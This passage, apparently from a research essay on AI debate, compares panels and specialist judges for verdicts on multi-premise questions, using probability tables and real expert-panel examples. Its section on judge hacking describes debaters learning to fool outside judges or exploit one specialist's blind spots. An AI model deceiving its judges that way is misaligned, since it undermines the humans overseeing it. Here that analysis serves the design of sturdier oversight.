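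If the answer is true, each expert voting on the whole question accepts it 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44% of the time, and a majority of the three accepts it 41% of the time. If they vote on each premise separately, a sound premise wins a majority 87% of the time, and all three premises do so 0.868³ = 65% of the time. If only the specialist in each premise's field votes on it, the true answer is accepted 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

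When the answer is false, two of the experts are outsiders on the flawed premise. Each of them accepts the whole answer with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315, and the specialist on that premise accepts it with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, so a majority accepts it 12% of the time. If the panel votes on each premise separately, a majority accepts the flawed premise 30% of the time and each sound premise 86.8% of the time, so the false answer gets through 0.30 × 0.868² = 23% of the time. If each premise is judged only by its specialist, the false answer gets through 0.1 × 0.9² = 8% of the time.

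| Method | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Correct verdicts if half of the answers are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the answer | 41% | 12% | 65% |
| Vote premise by premise | 65% | 23% | 71% |
| Premises divided among specialists | 73% | 8% | 82% |

Dividing the premises does best on both true and false answers, so it does best overall whatever share of answers is true. The two voting methods are closer, and voting on the answer would do better than voting on the premises if fewer than about 30% of the answers were true.

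*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear how much the dilemma matters in practice. With these figures, the dilemma would be common, since the two kinds of vote would disagree on 24% of true answers and 11% of false ones.

### What would change the ranking

The specialists' lead depends mostly on how poorly the outsiders judge. The table shows the share of correct verdicts under different assumptions, with half of the answers true in each case.

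| Change to the example | Vote on the answer | Vote premise by premise | Divided among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| Outsiders are right 80% of the time about sound and flawed premises | 79% | 87% | 82% |
| Outsiders are as good as specialists | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| The two outsiders on a premise always make the same mistakes | 57% | 55% | 82% |
| Debaters get 90% of flawed premises past outsiders | 53% | 52% | 82% |
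| Debaters get 90% of flawed premises past the entomologist and put every flaw there | 56% | 56% | 50% |

The calculation also assumes that the question splits cleanly into premises. Suppose a failed split, such as one that leaves out a premise, always gives the wrong verdict, while a vote on the answer is unaffected because the judges consider the whole question. Dividing the premises among specialists is then more accurate than a vote on the answer until about 22% of splits fail. Premise voting, which has a smaller advantage, loses it at about 10%. If a failed split still gives the right verdict half the time, dividing the premises among specialists remains more accurate until about 55% of splits fail.

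In this example, three specialists each rule on one of the three premises. A debate that narrows to one claim needs only one specialist, but it relies on the opponent to choose the right premise. If the opponent always challenges the flawed premise when there is one, the verdict is right 90% of the time. If the opponent picks at random, as might happen with an obfuscated argument, the verdict is right only 63% of the time. To be as accurate as the three specialists, the narrowed debate needs an opponent who finds the flaw in about 81% of false answers.

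### Expert hours, delay and exposure to judge hacking

Dividing the work also takes much less expert time. Suppose an expert needs one hour to assess a premise in their own field and two hours for one outside it. Each member of a three-person panel spends five hours assessing all three premises, for a total of 15 hours, whichever way the panel votes. Three specialists who each assess only the premise in their own field spend three hours in total, and a debate that narrows to a single claim takes one hour.

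With 15 hours, the organisers could instead have five specialists vote on each premise. They would reach the right verdict 98% of the time if the specialists' errors were independent, and still 82% of the time if all five specialists in each field made the same mistakes.

The specialists could finish in an hour if they worked at the same time, compared with five hours for the panel. If one premise depends on another, they have to work in sequence, which takes three hours. Finding the specialists could take much longer. A panel's members can be ready before the debate starts, but in a narrowing debate nobody knows which specialist to call until the dispute reaches its final claim.

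The last two rows of the table compare the methods' exposure to judge hacking. Debaters who learn to fool outsiders greatly damage a panel's judgments, but this skill doesn't help them when each part of the question goes to a specialist. Under decomposition, though, a debater who learns one entomologist's blind spots can win every debate that depends on them, while on a panel two other judges still have a vote. Drawing the specialist at random from a large pool would make personal blind spots harder to exploit, but it would not help against mistakes that most entomologists share.

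### The case for specialists and the case for a panel

The case for specialists is stronger when outsiders cannot follow a technical dispute even after both debaters have explained it. Specialists' verdicts also show where an argument failed. In the example, a panel voting on the answer rejects 88% of false answers, but a majority of its members assess every premise correctly only 29% of the time. Many of its rejections therefore rest on at least one mistake, and training on the panel's verdict may discourage the debater from using a sound premise. With a verdict on each premise, developers can reward each one separately and other people can challenge the reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention a similar advantage for democracies, where citizens can contest a decision more easily if they know its premises.

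The best argument for a panel is that debate may help its members judge premises outside their fields well enough. An opponent who turns a technical objection into a simple calculation could raise an economist's accuracy on an entomological premise from near chance to 80%, and a panel voting premise by premise would then be more accurate than the specialists. A panel that votes on the answer may also notice a missing premise or two premises that contradict each other. Voting on the answer may be the only workable choice when nobody knows how to split the question.

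Premise voting has good results in theory, but judges can misrepresent their views of the premises to get the answer they want. An economist who opposes the programme and expects the other two judges' votes to pass the whole answer could vote against a premise despite accepting it. Specialists who rule alone can do the same, and nobody can outvote them.

### Mixed designs

Specialists could rule on the premises while a panel checks whether the specialists used their terms in the same sense, whether the premises can all be true at once, and whether anything is missing.

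Suppose, in the same example, that 20% of splits fail. Without a check, dividing the premises among specialists gives the right answer 66% of the time. Now suppose a panel catches 70% of the failed splits, wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and votes on the whole answer whenever it rejects a split. The combined procedure gives the right answer 74% of the time. The check improves accuracy if more than about 4% of splits fail.

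Another mixed design would let everyone raise objections but leave specialists to rule on them. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) offers some support from panels of AI models that looked for mistakes in chains of reasoning. When a majority had to mark the same step, 86–93% of the reported mistakes were real, but the panels found only 38–63% of all the mistakes. Pooling every objection captured most of the benefit of having several judges. Discussion did better than simple pooling in four of the six panels and worse in two. In the mixed design, an entomologist could review objections from the economist and the epidemiologist. Some would be naive, but the entomologist might have missed others.

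Reviews of cancer hazards already combine separate assessments with a joint decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes experts from several disciplines to judge whether a substance or exposure can cause cancer. *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019) shows that they work first in subgroups and then in plenary sessions. IARC says the experts use set criteria to combine separate bodies of evidence on exposure, cancer in people, cancer in laboratory animals and biological mechanisms. Such criteria could stop members of a debate panel from giving their own field extra weight in the final decision. But IARC's experts combine several kinds of evidence about one hazard, whereas the mosquito programme needs every premise to hold.

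The research fellowship panels that Lamont and colleagues studied worked in a similar but less formal way. Members deferred to the specialist on each proposal, and then the panel chose among the proposals.

American courts tried a mixed design in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes the use of independent, court-appointed experts as a marked departure from the usual way of presenting testimony. Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw 8,600 cases, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants cause disease. According to CBS News, they found no definite link in toxicology, immunology, epidemiology or rheumatology, the study of diseases of connective tissue. They advised on the scientific premise and left the verdicts to the courts. A lawyer for women suing the manufacturers predicted that the findings would not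 survive cross-examination.

The panel took a slow two years, according to California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*, although many federal courts could use its members' videotaped testimony. It also had only one expert in each field. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported that lawyers for the women accused the rheumatologist of undisclosed contacts with a manufacturer, which replied that the contacts were minimal, proper and about arthritis treatments. The other three scientists came from different fields, so the panel would have needed a second rheumatologist to check the rheumatology independently.
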